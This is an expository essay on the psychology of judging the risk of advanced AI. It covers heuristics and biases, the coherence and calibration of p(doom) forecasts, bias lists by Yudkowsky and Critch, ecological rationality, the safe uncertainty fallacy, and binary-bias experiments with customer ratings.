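# Binary thinking, projection and motivated judgement about the risks of advanced AI: the psychological evidence

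## What the shortcuts are and why AI risk invites them

Psychologists who study judgement under uncertainty look at how people estimate the chance of things they cannot know for certain, such as whether a new firm will fail or whether a patient has a disease. Their best-known finding is that people seldom work out such chances and instead answer an easier question. This usually works well, but it sometimes leads to errors in a predictable direction.

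Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that advanced systems, which would match or surpass human abilities, carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Others think the danger is remote. People on both sides often give their view as a single number, their p(doom), which is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Shortcuts in thinking could push that number up or down. Psychologists can't easily find out whether this happens, because it is hard to tell an error from an unusual opinion when the event has no precedent.

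### Heuristics and biases

The research programme took its shape from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), an article in *Science* by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. The article compared judging probability to judging distance. People tend to see sharp objects as near. This rule has some merit, since distant things do tend to blur, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on clear days. A mental shortcut of this kind, which answers a hard question by way of an easier one, is a heuristic. The error it causes in fog is a bias, which means a systematic error in one direction, measured against a stated standard. Scattered mistakes that cancel out over many judgements are not bias, however large they are.

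Representativeness is the shortcut of judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles a typical member. Tversky and Kahneman tested it by having people read short personality sketches, supposedly picked at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and say how likely each sketch was to describe an engineer. Some participants heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. Bayes' rule, which sets how far evidence should change a belief, says to multiply the odds of an engineer in the group by the weight of the evidence in the sketch. Everyone read the same sketches, so that weight cancels out, and participants who heard of 70 engineers should have given odds (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times as high as those who heard of 30. Both sets of participants gave essentially the same answers. One sketch, of a man named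 Dick, contained no clues to his profession, and people put the chance that he was an engineer at 50% whatever the mix of the group. When they had no sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%, depending on the mix.

Psychologists call the proportion in the group the base rate, and the error base rate neglect. The name overstates the error, because later reviews concluded that people give base rates too little weight rather than none, as Davies and Roy-Stang note in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025).

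People who use the availability shortcut judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of well-known men and women and asked whether each list contained more men or more women. The men were more famous in some lists, and the women in others. Listeners wrongly said that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous, because famous names are easier to recall.

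When people have never experienced an event, they can judge its likelihood by how easily they imagine it, rather than by how easily they remember it. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a risky expedition. If someone vividly describes all the emergencies the party is not equipped for, the trip seems extremely dangerous, even though disasters that are easy to picture are not necessarily likely. The same shortcut can also make people grossly underestimate a risk when some of the dangers are hard to imagine.

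The way a question is structured can also determine whether people judge a probability too high or too low. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, which the 1974 article recounts, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance). Tversky and Kahneman attributed both mistakes to anchoring, in which people start from an available number, here the chance of a single draw, and adjust it too little. People therefore overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when every step must work, and underestimate the chance that a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, will break down when the failure of any one part is enough.

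People can make all of these errors without wanting the wrong answer. Several of the errors persisted even when experimenters paid for correct answers, and experienced researchers make them too when they rely on intuition.

### Binary thinking, affect, projection and motivated reasoning

Four other processes come up repeatedly in disputes about AI, and each has its own research literature.

Binary thinking means treating a matter of degree as a choice between two opposites. The general habit, which is stronger in some people than in others, is called dichotomous thinking. The binary bias is a more specific tendency to sort graded evidence into two bins and summarise it by the difference between their counts, so that a mildly worrying report weighs as much as an alarming one.

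The affect heuristic is judging risk and benefit by whether a thing feels good or bad. Someone who likes a technology tends to rate it as both useful and safe, even though useful things can be dangerous. Davies and Roy-Stang use the term more loosely, for how easily people recall events that stirred them, which is closer to the availability heuristic.

Projection means assuming that another mind, human or artificial, shares one's own preferences, abilities or difficulties. A person may assume that a machine would seek power because people do, or that it could never do a task that people find hard.

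People engage in motivated reasoning when they weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want, whether for comfort, self-interest or group loyalty. An engineer whose salary depends on AI has a reason to find it safe, while a campaigner whose standing depends on warnings has a reason to find it dangerous. The error comes from wanting a particular answer, unlike the errors in the experiments with sketches and marbles.

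### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond pointed out that researchers measure judgement against two different standards. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, defines coherence criteria as those based on logic or some other formal model, and correspondence criteria as those based on accuracy in predicting or judging real events. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, complains that later writers stretched both words until "correspondence" could include speed or even evolutionary success. The narrow senses are enough for forecasts, where coherence means that a person's answers fit together and correspondence means that they match what happens.

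The study of engineers and lawyers was a test of coherence. The answers broke a rule of probability, whatever Dick's profession was. The same kind of test works on forecasts of human extinction. Suppose a person gives a 3% chance that humanity will die out from any cause by 2100 and a 5% chance that AI will have killed everyone by then. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, and we can see the mistake without waiting until 2100. Collins, Mandel and colleagues write in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that such a check needs only two logically related answers.

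The coherence check cannot show which probability is right. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a gambler who thinks tails becomes more likely with every head. His probabilities may be consistent with one another, but they are still wrong about coins. Similarly, one forecaster could put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% and another at 30%, and both would pass the check if each answered every related question consistently. Even when the check reveals an error, it does not show whether the person is too frightened or too calm.

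A coherent set of beliefs about extinction is only weak evidence that the beliefs are right. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) explain why coherence and accuracy should be linked in theory. Perfectly accurate probabilities must be coherent, and on reasonable measures of accuracy, every incoherent set of estimates has some coherent set that beats it whatever happens. Earlier experiments, with doctors and professional economists among the participants, had nonetheless found little or no link. Zhu and colleagues asked 268 people, from poker novices to experts, how often various three-card combinations would turn up in 1,000 deals. In each set of questions the outcomes excluded one another and covered every possibility, so the estimates should have added up to 1,000. People whose totals came closer to 1,000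 on one set also tended to be more accurate on other sets, and this held for novices and experts alike. Cards have fixed and known odds, though, and when Collins and colleagues reanalysed answers to general-knowledge questions and statistical problems, they found that coherence on one task had only a limited ability to predict accuracy on another.

Judging forecasts by correspondence requires many outcomes. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, she may have been wrong, or her estimate may have been sound and an unlikely event occurred. A better test is to collect all the events to which she gave 10% and check whether about one in ten happened. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. People can do badly on this test. In most studies that asked for ranges that should contain the true value of some quantity 98% of the time,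 the true value fell outside the range in about 30% of cases, rather than the intended 2%.

No one can check forecasts of human extinction against a record of past cases, because it has never happened and no one would survive to record it. Anyone who scores these forecasts will do so in a world where extinction has not yet occurred, which makes low estimates look better whether or not they were reasonable. Outcomes therefore cannot currently show that an estimate of 0.1% is complacent or that one of 30% is alarmist.

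Shorter-term questions about AI, such as whether a system will pass a given test by next summer or how much a company will spend on computing in a year, are soon resolved, and a forecaster can answer dozens of them. But *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance: short-run questions resolve quickly, but their relevance to catastrophe is debatable, while the long-run questions that matter most may take decades to resolve.

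A good record on everyday questions also doesn't guarantee good judgement about rare disasters. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. The number is this large largely because the two forecast different events, and only about one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. Testing both on the same long list of rare events would distinguish them with far fewer forecasts. But those events could not be extinctions, and it is uncertain whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries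 over to forecasting extinction.

### Why advanced AI is hard to judge

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a crash because it has data on thousands of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of cases a reference class, and AI catastrophe has no obvious one. The essay on unreliable probabilities contrasts AI catastrophe with asteroid strikes. Humans have never experienced a civilisation-ending impact either, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution as comparisons, but the essay finds that neither provides any information about the chance of losing control of a superintelligent machine.

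That verdict is debatable. The essay grants that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and it quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who holds that even apparently unique political events belong to some broader class. A Greek exit from the euro, for instance, would have been one more case of a state leaving an international agreement. But the estimate depends heavily on which class a person chooses. Filing AI under "new technologies that people feared" gives a low risk, while filing it under "species that met a more capable rival" gives a high one. Without an agreed base rate, resemblance and ease of imagination can influence the estimate more. Tversky and Kahneman's results make this likely, though their experiments concerned far more ordinary subjects. Availability could bias the estimate in either direction. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that films about killer robots may lead people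 to overestimate the danger, but also that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody can remember one.

Experience does little to correct such errors when feedback is slow or absent. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, practice produces expertise only when the task is predictable and people get immediate, accurate feedback. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) likewise requires a predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities before a professional's intuition can be trusted. An AI researcher gets immediate, accurate feedback on whether a program runs, but almost none on whether humanity will keep control of its machines over the next fifty years. Her technical knowledge may therefore inform her forecast without making her gut feeling about it reliable.

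People also disagree about what they are forecasting, so some of the apparent disagreement about AI risk may be about definitions. Davies and Roy-Stang define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system whose general capabilities exceed those of the average human in nearly all domains. Replacing "the average human" with "the best human expert" may change the expected arrival date by years. Similarly, a forecaster who counts a permanent loss of human control as a "catastrophe" will give a higher figure than one with the same beliefs who counts only extinction.

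Meanwhile, AI keeps changing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would stall, continue at its present pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Too much fear and too little can both do harm, because governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

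Laypeople can defer to experts on most technical risks, but experts' estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by orders of magnitude, and argument has not brought them together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when specialists spent four months debating existential threats with superforecasters, people chosen for their strong records in earlier forecasting contests, neither group changed the other's views much. At least some of the experts must be far from the truth, but the spread of their estimates doesn't show which ones.

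## Arguments that carry known biases over to AI risk

We cannot yet tell from outcomes whether people fear advanced AI too much or too little, so several writers have argued from psychology instead. They take an error that experimenters have found in other judgements, such as those about floods or causes of death, and infer that people make the same error about AI. The experiments are mostly sound, but the inference works only if AI resembles those subjects in the respects that cause the error, and none of these writers tested whether it does.

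### Yudkowsky's chapter on global risks

The best-known argument of this kind is in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. The chapter is about global disasters in general, and AI is one of several examples.

Yudkowsky uses research on floods to argue that people underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody remembers an extinction. People on flood plains refuse insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, and they seem to prepare only for floods up to the size of the worst they have lived through. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also make people feel safe and take fewer precautions, so average yearly damage rises. By analogy, a society that has only seen AI make small mistakes may expect future mistakes to be small too.

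People also respond too weakly to the size of a disaster, an error that psychologists call scope neglect. In one experiment, three groups said how large a tax rise they would accept to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that image makes them feel. Similarly, when researchers made the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water 600 times as high, people were willing to pay only about four times as much to reduce it.

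Yudkowsky concludes that a tenfold rise in deaths does not make people ten times as determined to prevent them. This bias, called scope neglect, concerns how much people care about an outcome rather than how likely they think it is. It could explain why someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction does nothing about it, but not why she said 5% rather than 50%.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied overconfidence by asking people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and even at a million to one or more they were right only 90% of the time. Yudkowsky infers that when an expert says "a million to one" without actuarial data or a well-confirmed model, the real odds are probably more like 20 to 1, though he calls the conversion inexact. This stretches the evidence,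 because the participants were choosing between two answers, one of which had to be true, whereas most of the disasters people can imagine never happen. If experts had dismissed a hundred separate doomsday predictions at a million to one, Yudkowsky's rule would imply that about five of them would come true.

He criticises one of his own forecasts just as harshly. He had once put a 90% chance on someone developing AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year, but by 2008 he considered this "complete gibberish".

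The chapter also covers the conjunction fallacy, in which extra detail makes a story seem more likely even though each detail can only make it less likely. Yudkowsky argues that a detailed disaster scenario is less probable than it feels, and so is a detailed reassurance that holds only if five separate things all go right.

Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that extinction triggers a separate mode of thinking. People who would never hurt a child, he writes, hear about the end of humanity and remark that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. They treat the subject as they would a myth or a film, where nobody needs expertise to make a prediction. Yudkowsky presents this as anecdotal and notes that no one had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk. Even if he is right, thinking of extinction as a story might lead people either to dismiss the risk or to embellish it.

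### Lists of biases among developers and policymakers

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, applied the same method to the people who build AI. In 2018 he drafted a list of biases for a report that was later published as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). The published version left out the list because a prospective co-author worried that AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science. Critch later posted the list online as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*.

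Critch is concerned with what he calls prepotent AI, meaning AI that humans collectively could not stop from transforming the world, on at least the scale of the industrial revolution, once someone had deployed it. Developers might fail to notice that they had built such a system, or might wrongly believe that it was safe. He names five biases that could lead them astray:

- The illusion of control is an inflated expectation of one's own success.
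- Scope insensitivity is another name for scope neglect.
- Escalation of commitment means persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it. Software teams seem especially prone to this.
- The mere-exposure effect is a growing fondness for whatever one sees often.
- Optimism bias is the belief that one is less at risk than one's peers, for example of divorce or a car accident.

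Many famous findings in psychology had failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, so Critch chose effects with a good replication record. The evidence for mere exposure includes a meta-analysis of 208 experiments. However, a reliable effect may not apply to judgements about AI risk. The mere-exposure experiments show that people come to like what they see often, but a developer may like a system without thinking it safe. Optimism bias concerns how people judge their own risks compared with other people's. It could lead a developer to think her system safer than her rivals' systems, but it does little to explain why she would underestimate the risk of a disaster that would kill everyone.

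Critch mostly leaves out errors that lead people to overestimate the risk. He acknowledges that exaggerating a technology's dangers could deprive humanity of its benefits, but he thinks this isn't holding AI back, because AI researchers are well funded and generally optimistic. That is a reason to worry more about complacency among developers, though it doesn't show that complacency is the more common error among people in general.

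Davies and Roy-Stang aimed to extend Yudkowsky's work with a longer list of about twenty biases. Psychologists have named more than 200, often giving several names to the same one, so any such list depends on how its authors choose. Davies and Roy-Stang started from Yudkowsky's chapter, two papers on management and a website's catalogue of biases, and picked those that seemed relevant to AI. They then dropped any for which the evidence seemed less convincing or they could not think of a meaningful example. A bias could therefore stay on the list because they could imagine it affecting judgements about AI, even if it does not affect them.

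Davies and Roy-Stang acknowledge this gap and propose experiments to fill it, though they ran none of them. In one, people would play an online game alongside an AI that obeyed them 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, then rate how much control they had. This would test the illusion of control, because the experimenters would know how much control people actually had. In another, people would read a headline saying that experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10, or at 1 in 10,000, and researchers would see whether their attitudes changed. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest this as a test of priming, in which exposure to an idea influences later judgements without people noticing. But a reader who worries more after seeing the 1 in 10 estimate may simply be taking the experts seriously, which the experiment could not distinguish from bias.

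### Biases that can push either way

Most of the biases on these lists could make people either too calm or too alarmed. Some of the possibilities in the table come from the works above, and others follow from the biases' definitions. The bandwagon effect, which Davies and Roy-Stang include, is the tendency to adopt a view because it is popular.

| Bias | How it could make people too calm | How it could make people too alarmed |
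|---|---|---|
| Availability | Nobody remembers an extinction | Films and headlines supply vivid disasters |
| Scope neglect | A billion deaths feel little worse than a million | A one-in-a-million chance feels as serious as one in a hundred |
| Overconfidence | An expert dismisses catastrophe at a million to one | A forecaster is 99% sure of doom |
| Escalation of commitment | A developer persists with a design that is hard to make safe | A campaigner repeats a warning after the evidence for it weakens |
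| Bandwagon effect | Colleagues treat the danger as silly | Colleagues treat the danger as obvious |
| Optimism bias | Developers think their own system is the safe one | None obvious |

These explanations are flexible enough that films can be blamed for both fear of AI and complacency about it. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite *The Terminator* as though it were a documentary, but he also suggests that films make people complacent because the world usually gets saved. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, blame films only for fear. They list 17 examples, from *Metropolis* to *Ex Machina*, which they say leave people prone to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The list includes *Short Circuit* and *Bicentennial Man*, whose robot heroes are gentle. They also mention availability, but to explain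 why people like AI in medicine and education.

The word "availability" fits all of these cases because it doesn't specify what will come to mind, which determines whether people overestimate or underestimate a risk. In a study of causes of death that Yudkowsky describes, people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and their errors closely matched how much newspapers reported each cause. Newspapers often write about an AI catastrophe, which could offset the lack of any memory of one. To predict which effect would be stronger, researchers would have to measure what people recall when asked about AI. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, object more broadly that psychologists gave up precise models of judgement in favour of one-word labels such as "availability" and "anchoring".

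### Explaining a belief without refuting it

A belief about AI might be true even if someone could show that a bias produced it. A person who fears AI only because she saw *The Terminator* could be right, and so could a person who feels safe only because he owns shares in an AI company. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Yudkowsky warns against this at the end of his chapter. He says that critics should first look for factual errors in a view, and that if there are none, its holders' psychology doesn't matter.

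Hilliard and colleagues do at least assess the threat before asking why the public fears it. They cite forecasts in which superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance, and AI experts a 3% chance, that AI will cause human extinction, and they conclude that the threat is low. But with about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths, and even a 0.38% chance amounts to about 30 million. If these forecasts are right, public fear may not need a psychological explanation. It would be the same fallacy in reverse to dismiss the paper's conclusion because two of its three authors work for Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for managing AI, and so may want people to feel comfortable with the technology.

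The origin of a belief matters when the belief itself is the evidence. If an expert states a p(doom) without giving reasons, the number is testimony. If she would give the same number whatever the facts were, the number is not evidence about the risk. Nor does her bias show that the opposite is true, just as a broken thermometer that reads "hot" doesn't show that the room is cold.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, shows how easy it is to miss this. Its author, who has a background in mathematics and computer science, attributes a former belief in the danger to three biases. The first comes from misleading language, such as "self-driving", which makes a car sound like a thinking driver when "pre-driven" would be more accurate. The second is the wish for a cosmically important job, and the third is that percentages discourage people from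 stating extremely small chances. These may be good reasons to distrust the old belief, but no amount of self-examination could support the post's further suggestion that the chance of AI safety work being effective is below 10⁻⁵⁰. Commenters asked to see the arguments about AI itself.

Yudkowsky had changed his mind in the opposite direction. He once expected AI to bring greater benefits than any other technology and felt no anxiety about it, but he now thinks his hopes kept him from seeing the risks. Both writers attribute the bias to their own earlier views.

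People can easily use a list of biases in this one-sided way. Yudkowsky calls familiarity with biases "dangerous knowledge" because someone who knows many can always find one in an unwelcome argument, which makes them harder to persuade than someone who knows none. He urges readers to examine their own ideas as severely as other people's, but he does not fully manage this himself. When he asks why so few people act on existential risks, all of his roughly ten psychological explanations are reasons for doing too little.

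### When a shortcut is not an error

All of these arguments depend on the premise that a shortcut makes judgement worse. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have disputed this for decades. They hold that whether a shortcut is good or bad depends on the environment in which someone uses it, a view known as ecological rationality.

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison of prediction methods on 20 data sets, with tasks such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. The standard statistical method, multiple regression, calculates how much weight to give each clue. A rule called tallying gives every clue the same weight and counts how many favour each option. Another rule, take-the-best, checks the clues one at a time, starting with the one that has most often been right, and bases the choice on the first clue that tells the two options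 apart. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, while regression used 7.7. Regression fitted the known data best, but both simple rules were better at predicting new cases.

The explanation lies in how errors add up. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, a method's average squared error in estimating a true value is the sum of two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

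Bias here is how far a method's average estimate is from the truth, and variance is how much its estimates would change if they were based on a different sample. Suppose one method is right on average but its estimates have a variance of 100. Its average squared error is 0² + 100 = 100. Another method is 5 too high on average but has a variance of only 9, so its average squared error is 5² + 9 = 34. The second method is more accurate despite its bias. When data are scarce, a complex method often has high variance because it fits accidents in the sample as if they were real patterns.

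This casts doubt on some of the labels in the debate about AI. The binary bias, for example, is close to tallying, which means counting evidence without weighing it. Tallying throws away information, but people wouldn't necessarily predict better if they kept it. Tallying did well when outcomes were hard to predict, when there were few cases for each clue, and when the clues overlapped. Arguments about AI risk seem to meet these conditions.

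There are no past cases of an AI catastrophe. Take-the-best ranks clues by how often they have been right, and no clue about human extinction has such a record. "No technology has ever wiped us out" and "more capable species displace weaker ones" are each a simple rule based on one good reason, and the 20 comparisons give no basis for ranking one above the other. Gigerenzer's work therefore gives critics a reason to stop calling every shortcut a mistake, but it doesn't show that anyone's gut feeling about AI is right.

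### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people respond to the lack of evidence by declining to estimate the risk. The economist Tyler Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism" in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He also argued that people who discuss the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how the world might end than how it might hold together.

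Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People would have no idea what it would do, and they would not find that reassuring.

Alexander considers several ways to repair the argument. One is to appeal to the base rate of inventions destroying humanity, which he rejects because another reference class gives the opposite answer. Another is to say that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. This fails because the outcomes need not be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by listing more outcomes.

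Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance has a similar flaw. He says that if we know nothing about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" cannot all have a 50% chance, because no two of them can be true together and their probabilities would add up to 150%. He does not use this rule for his estimate of a 33% chance of extinction, which he says comes from thinking about the question for a long time.

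Cowen's case is also better than the fallacy suggests. He supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it. His main argument for going ahead is that standing still is not a safe option, because the calm of recent decades is ending anyway and a country that holds back may face the upheaval without the benefits. Alexander's reply does not address this argument. The argument has a weakness, though, because even if change is inevitable, people may be able to choose a slower or safer version of it. Cowen also predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, which is hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism.

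The opposite fallacy is to reason that because we cannot know what AI will do, it will be a disaster. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* pointed out that real uncertainty about safety would make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Someone who cites uncertainty only to defend the estimate she already had is not treating the question as uncertain. She may still have good reason to demand proof of safety before anyone builds a dangerous machine, because even a small chance of extinction can justify great caution. But that is a judgement about what to do, and she can make it without thinking disaster is likely.

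## Laboratory experiments on sorting evidence into good and bad

The binary bias is a more precise idea than a label such as "availability" because it describes how people combine mixed findings into one overall impression. Experimenters can therefore predict what impression a given set of findings should leave and test whether people form it. Most experiments so far have used health claims and customer ratings.

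### The imbalance score

When people read conflicting evidence, they start by dividing it in two, according to Fisher and Keil (2018), in *The Binary Bias*. They take some midpoint, which may be printed on the scale or may be their own guess, and put each item on one side of it or the other. They pay too little attention to how far an item lies from the midpoint. Their overall impression then follows the difference in size between the two piles, which Fisher and Keil call the imbalance score:

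imbalance score = number of positive items − number of negative items

Merely counting good and bad reports can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten reports rate a new technology on a scale from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). Six rate it +1 and four rate it −4. The average is (6 × 1 − 4 × 4) ÷ 10 = −1.0, so the reports are unfavourable overall. But the imbalance score is 6 − 4 = +2, so someone who only counts will come away with a favourable impression. If all the signs were reversed, the average would be +1.0 and the same person would come away with an unfavourable impression.

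People can show the bias without ignoring strength completely. Suppose a reader gives each −4 report *w* times as much weight as a +1 report. An accurate reader has *w* = 4, and one who only counts reports has *w* = 1. The total is 6 − 4*w*, which is positive only if *w* is below 1.5. A reader with *w* = 2 would underestimate the harm but still conclude that the technology was harmful. The bias must be severe to reverse the conclusion in this example, but a mild bias could reverse it if the evidence were more evenly matched.

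The Association for Psychological Science, which published *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, describes the paper's main experiments. In one, Fisher and Keil randomly assigned each of 605 online participants to a topic involving scientific reports, eyewitness testimony, social judgements or consumer reviews. Everyone read 17 claims about how two things were related. For example, one claim was that scientists had found that a new medicine made people twice as likely to feel hungry, and another was that it made them four times less likely to. Participants then rated their overall impression of the evidence. Their ratings rose and fell with the imbalance score. The first claim they read also influenced their ratings.

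This link would prove little by itself, because a set with more positive items usually has a higher average too. To separate the two, an experimenter needs sets with the same average but a different balance of good and bad ratings. For instance, the ratings 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 both average 3, but the first set has four good ratings and two bad ones, while the second has the reverse. According to *Understand the Binary Bias*, on the legal news site JD Supra, Fisher and Keil used sets of this kind, and people misjudged the average in the direction of whichever group, good or bad, had more ratings. They also report that other statistical features of the sets could not explain the effect.

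In two further online studies, people saw data as bar charts, pie charts, dot plots or verbal descriptions, and the imbalance score again predicted their estimates. The imbalance also influenced their judgements of menu prices and their decisions about which factories emitted more carbon dioxide. A quirk of one type of chart could not have produced all of these results.

The Association for Psychological Science counts six studies in the paper and JD Supra counts nine, perhaps because one of them counted the parts of a study separately. The abstract gives the total number of participants, 1,851, but not the number of studies.

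When Fisher and Keil's participants judged an average, they only had to describe the numbers in front of them, so ignoring some of the information in those numbers could not make the description more accurate. Tallying, which also counts without weighing, did well in the comparisons that Gigerenzer and Brighton described, but those were tests of prediction. A person who uses evidence to predict something else may have a better reason to ignore some of it. For example, if the most dramatic studies of a medicine tend to be the least reliable, she is right to give them less weight than their results suggest.

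Fisher and Keil suspect that the bias lets people process a lot of information quickly. They suggest it may have originated in binary choices, such as whether to eat something that could be food or poison. Many modern choices are also binary, such as a legislator's vote for or against a bill. The problem arises when people sort the evidence into two categories before combining it. In the example of the ten reports, a legislator who averages the reports before deciding will call the technology harmful, while one who labels each report "good" or "bad" and counts the labels will call it beneficial.

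### Customer ratings

The largest set of experiments on the bias concerns star ratings on shopping websites. In *Seeing Stars*, Fisher, Newman and Dhar (2018) ran ten studies and found that people separate good ratings (fours and fives) from bad ones (ones and twos), but do not distinguish enough between a four and a five or between a one and a two. A product with more good ratings than bad therefore seems better than its average implies, and this affected what people decided to buy.

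In *The impact of data visualization choices on data interpretation*, the market researcher Kristen Miles describes three rating experiments from the Yale School of Management that appear to belong to this series. In one, people chose between two restaurants. The first had a higher average rating, but it also had more low ratings and fewer high ones than the second. People who saw only the averages chose the first restaurant, while those who saw the full spread of ratings chose the second.

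That choice might be sensible for a diner who cares a lot about avoiding a bad meal and very little about whether a good one deserves four stars or five, because the number of good ratings then matters more to her than the average. Economists describe such preferences as diminishing utility. Fisher, Newman and Dhar report that diminishing utility does not account for their results.

Another experiment that Miles describes changed only the labels on the scale. When the labels ran from "very poor" to "very good", people read the chart almost exactly as they read one with no labels. When the labels ran from "fair" to "extremely good", so that even the lowest rating was not bad, people interpreted the same bars differently. This suggests that people divide an unlabelled scale into good and bad by default, and that a designer can change the division by changing the labels.

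Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Histogram Distortion Bias in Consumer Choices*, offer a rival explanation for some of these findings. They think that people looking at a bar chart give too much weight to the longest bars, whatever ratings those bars stand for. In their model, a bar that represents a share *p* of the ratings looks as though it had the length

t(p) = p + λp²

where λ measures the strength of the distortion. The perceived shares are these lengths divided by their total. Suppose 60% of customers give a product five stars and 40% give it one star. With λ = 5, a value that Lu and colleagues use in one of their illustrations, the longer bar has a perceived length of 0.6 + 5 × 0.36 = 2.4 and the shorter one 0.4 + 5 × 0.16 = 1.2. The 60% therefore looks like two thirds, and the perceived average rises from 3.4 stars to about 3.7.

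In their experiments, people sometimes preferred a product with a lower average because of the shape of its chart. Some even chose a product over one that was at least as likely to reach each level of quality and more likely to reach some levels, which violates a rule called first-order stochastic dominance. Lu and colleagues found the same distortion when they used charts to show lottery odds.

The two explanations predict different reactions when the longest bar on a chart moves from four stars to five. A person who overweights long bars should think much better of the product, while a person with the binary bias should hardly change their opinion. Fisher, Newman and Dhar report that prominent bars did not drive their effect, and Fisher and Keil found the bias with written claims, which have no bars. But readers may make both errors. If experts' p(doom) estimates are shown in the same kind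 of bar chart, Lu and colleagues' model implies that readers would overestimate the share of experts in the longest bar.

### The average and the dividing point

*Weighting ratings* (Ocean, 2023), a study from the University of Warwick, gives less support to the simple version of the binary bias. It included two online experiments, with usable data from 501 and 775 participants. Participants saw charts of ratings for ten real products and services, along with the average rating, and judged the quality of each on a scale from 0 to 100.

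People relied mainly on the average rating. Each extra star in the average raised judged quality by about 25 points, and a simple model built mostly on the average explained more than 60% of the variation in answers. In the first experiment, Ocean removed some one-star and five-star ratings from the charts without changing the average. This raised judged quality only slightly, and in the main analysis the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

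The experiment couldn't test well whether the balance between good and bad ratings matters, because Ocean removed ratings from both ends of the scale, which left the balance almost unchanged too. If fours and fives count as good and ones and twos as bad, the gap between them, as a share of all ratings, moved by less than five percentage points for every product. The ten original products also rank in nearly the same order by average as by balance, so someone who relied only on the balance would have answered much like someone who relied only on the average. The same is probably true of most products on shopping sites, so the binary bias may do little harm except when the average and the balance favour different products.

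Ocean also estimated how much each rating contributed to people's judgements. The calculation assumes that people average the ratings but give some more weight than others. If they gave all ratings equal weight, each rating in the table would be worth its face value.

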